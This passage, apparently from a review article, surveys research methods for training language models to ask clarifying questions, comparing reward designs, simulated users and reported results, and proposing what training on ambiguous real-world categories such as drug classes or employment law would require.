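|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Conversations with labelled turns | The labelled action, followed by a good final answer | F1 of 68 on PACIFIC |
| SpeakRL | 25,000 synthetic booking conversations | The required format, and a question that a judge model rates highly | Completed tasks rose from 26% to 46% |
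| CIGAsk | PACIFIC and two similar sets | A correct answer, an informative reply, and asking only about questions labelled ambiguous | F1 of 80 on PACIFIC |
| M R and colleagues | 290 picture descriptions with details hidden | The share of hidden details recovered | Details recovered rose from 28% to 78% |

In ACT, each turn of a conversation is labeled beforehand as one where the model should answer or one where it should ask. The model writes a response to one turn. If it answers when it should ask, or asks when it should answer, the response becomes an example of what to avoid. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer, and the whole exchange counts as good or bad depending on that answer. ACT then uses DPO, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, but their method determines from the results whether asking was worthwhile instead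 of relying on labels.

The other three methods in the table use GRPO, a type of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same request and favours those that score above the group's average.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote SpeakRL's conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains by adding ambiguities to an existing collection of dialogues. After training, Qwen2.5-7B completed 46.2% of tasks, up from 25.6%, and conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. It did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4 (44.1%). However, DPO on pairs of conversations with and without the clarifying question reached 45.7%, so the more elaborate rewards added little. Claude also played the users and judged the questions, and the test came from the same source as the training data, so the model may have learned what works with Claude and these bookings.

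### Learning to ask by habit

SpeakRL gives a model the full reward for format only if its output includes a clarifying question, and subtracts nothing if the question is unnecessary. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could teach an agent to ask long or repetitive questions. That doesn't seem to have happened in their tests, since conversations became shorter, but those tests were full of ambiguities that needed a question. An assistant trained the same way might ask everyone who mentions a statin which one they take, including someone who only wants to know what statins are for.

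CIGAsk addresses this choice more directly. When a question is labelled ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 points for asking for clarification and loses 0.3 for answering straight away. When the question is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking, and answering earns only the reward for a correct answer.

A second reward depends on how useful the user's reply was. A copy of the model that doesn't change during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply:

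gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1, and the model receives 0.3 times that. In one example, the user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that listed a company's figures for two years. An untrained model asked for more context, learned nothing new and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

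Li and colleagues tested each reward by removing it. Without the bonus and penalties for deciding when to ask, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of the ambiguous questions in PACIFIC, down from 87%. Without the reward for informative replies, it still asked on 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. After the earlier training stage, in which it imitated example conversations, the model never asked.

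The full version also asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, so in every 100 questions it would ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, making roughly three in five of its clarifying questions unnecessary. The same training worked much better on Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous questions and 3% of the clear ones. Li and colleagues compare this favourably with Berant and colleagues' 43% and 21%, but Berant and colleagues' model was often told that asking carried a high penalty, which favoured asking less.

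CIGAsk's behaviour on new material is hard to judge. The Qwen version asked for clarification on 9.4% of a sample from Natural Questions, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it doesn't ask too much. But AmbigQA's annotators judged over half of such questions ambiguous. Even if that figure is too high, the model probably failed to ask about many ambiguous questions.

A model can also learn to stop asking questions too early. For example, it might ask which country an employee works in and then state a notice period without finding out how long they have worked there. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) used requests that needed up to three questions. After one training run with GRPO, the model answered after a single question on 84% of the requests that needed two or three. A model trained with ArCHer, another reinforcement learning method, asked the right number of questions on 65%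 of requests that needed two and 34% of those that needed three. A model trained only to imitate examples did so on 89% and 67%, respectively.

### What simulated users get wrong

In nearly all of this training, a language model plays a user who knows exactly what they mean and says so when asked. Li and colleagues' simulated user is given the intended reading and replies in under 20 words. They also tried replacing GPT-4o in this role with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose replies were consistent with the intended reading in only one of the eight cases they checked. The assistant trained with the smaller model asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% with GPT-4o. It had learned that asking wasn't much use, which would be sensible if real users replied that badly, but these replies were the simulator's mistakes.

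Some simulators allow for less helpful users. The simulated user in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) can be vague or change its mind, though its instructions describe both as rare. Training with more difficult users doesn't necessarily produce a better assistant. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested training in which only part of each user's reply reached the agent. The researchers tried using such users throughout, mixing them with ideal ones, and introducing them gradually. None of these methods worked better for users who say little than training with only ideal users. M R and colleagues found something similar with simulated users who stopped replying partway through. When tested with such users, the assistant trained with them recovered 66% of the hidden details, compared with 69% for the one trained with patient users.

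Real conversations seem to be a better source of difficulty. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants on writing tasks. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person, and the other was trained on messages people had sent to chatbots, taken from a large public collection.

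People preferred the assistant trained with a model role-playing the user to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a model that imitates real user messages to the untrained assistant 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57% of the time. In an automatic test, giving the role-playing model a personality, such as impatience, helped somewhat, but using a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that role-playing models are too predictable and cooperative, so an assistant trained with them learns to deal with a narrow range of behaviour. They didn't study clarifying questions separately.

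M R and colleagues also used a role-playing model, but their training did help real people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant could ask about the missing details, and its reward was the share of them that appeared in its final description. With no questions allowed, the trained model got 14% of the details and the untrained one 15%, so the gain came from asking, not better guesses.

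In a test with 76 people, each saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and the pictures were closer to the photograph. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were longer too.

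The two studies' results probably differ because their participants knew different things. Participants who could look at the photograph throughout were much like the simulated user, who had the complete description. Those in the writing study had looser goals that could change as they read the drafts. A role-playing simulator may therefore be good enough to train an assistant for the warfarin patient, who knows the name of the drug and only has to be asked, but it is a poor stand-in for the carer, who doesn't know there is a name to look for.

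The assistant in the picture study was set to keep asking up to 15 questions, so the people using it also decided when to stop. When the assistant had to decide for itself with simulated users, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when it had to ask one question for each hidden detail.

### What training on real categories would need

None of these teams trained a model on requests that name a class of drugs, a body of law or a language with several varieties. Most of their data are trivia, company accounts or bookings, and their methods would need several changes to handle such requests.

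Developers would need evidence of how likely each reading is. Zhang and colleagues create one simulated user for each accepted answer, and Berant and colleagues give every reading the same weight. In the earlier translation example, guessing Brazilian Portuguese was slightly better than asking because 80% of users wanted it. If training treated both varieties as equally likely, guessing would score only 7, compared with 8.5 for asking, and the model would learn to ask when it should guess. A developer could estimate the real shares from what users go on to specify, as search engines do, or by asking a sample of users what they meant.

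The reward would have to reflect the consequences of a mistake. A reward based on word overlap treats naming the wrong drug the same as naming the wrong actress. For medicines, the developer could check the answer against the label of the simulated user's drug and subtract far more for dangerous advice than for unhelpful advice. *When and What to Ask* (2026) takes a step toward this. Its training data include medical exam questions with details removed, and a judge model checks which of the missing details the assistant asked about, although such questions still differ from the messages that patients write.

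The training examples would need to include many requests whose answer is the same for every member of the category. If "Can I take my statin with grapefruit?" appears beside "What are statins for?" and "Should I tell my surgeon about my statin?", the model can't decide whether to ask from the word "statin" alone. People with relevant knowledge would have to check any labels. An American annotator may well mark a question about notice periods as clear, and CIGAsk would then penalise the model for asking which country the user works in.

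The model also needs to learn not to ask for what the user has already told it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains a model to ask about software tasks, checks each question for redundancy by having a model try to answer it from the context provided. A similar check could discourage an assistant from asking which blood thinner the user means when the user named warfarin ten messages earlier.

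The simulated users would have to include people who don't know the answer, such as a carer who replies "the small white ones", and students who aren't taking any of the drugs. They should sometimes object to a wrong assumption and sometimes fail to notice it, so that the model can learn when stating its assumption is enough. Their replies could come from a simulator trained on real messages, although public chat logs may contain few replies to clarifying questions because assistants ask so few.

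Researchers should then test the finished model on categories it didn't train on. For example, if it trained on questions about statins and Portuguese, they could give it employment law questions from people in several countries and check whether each person received the rule that applies where they work.
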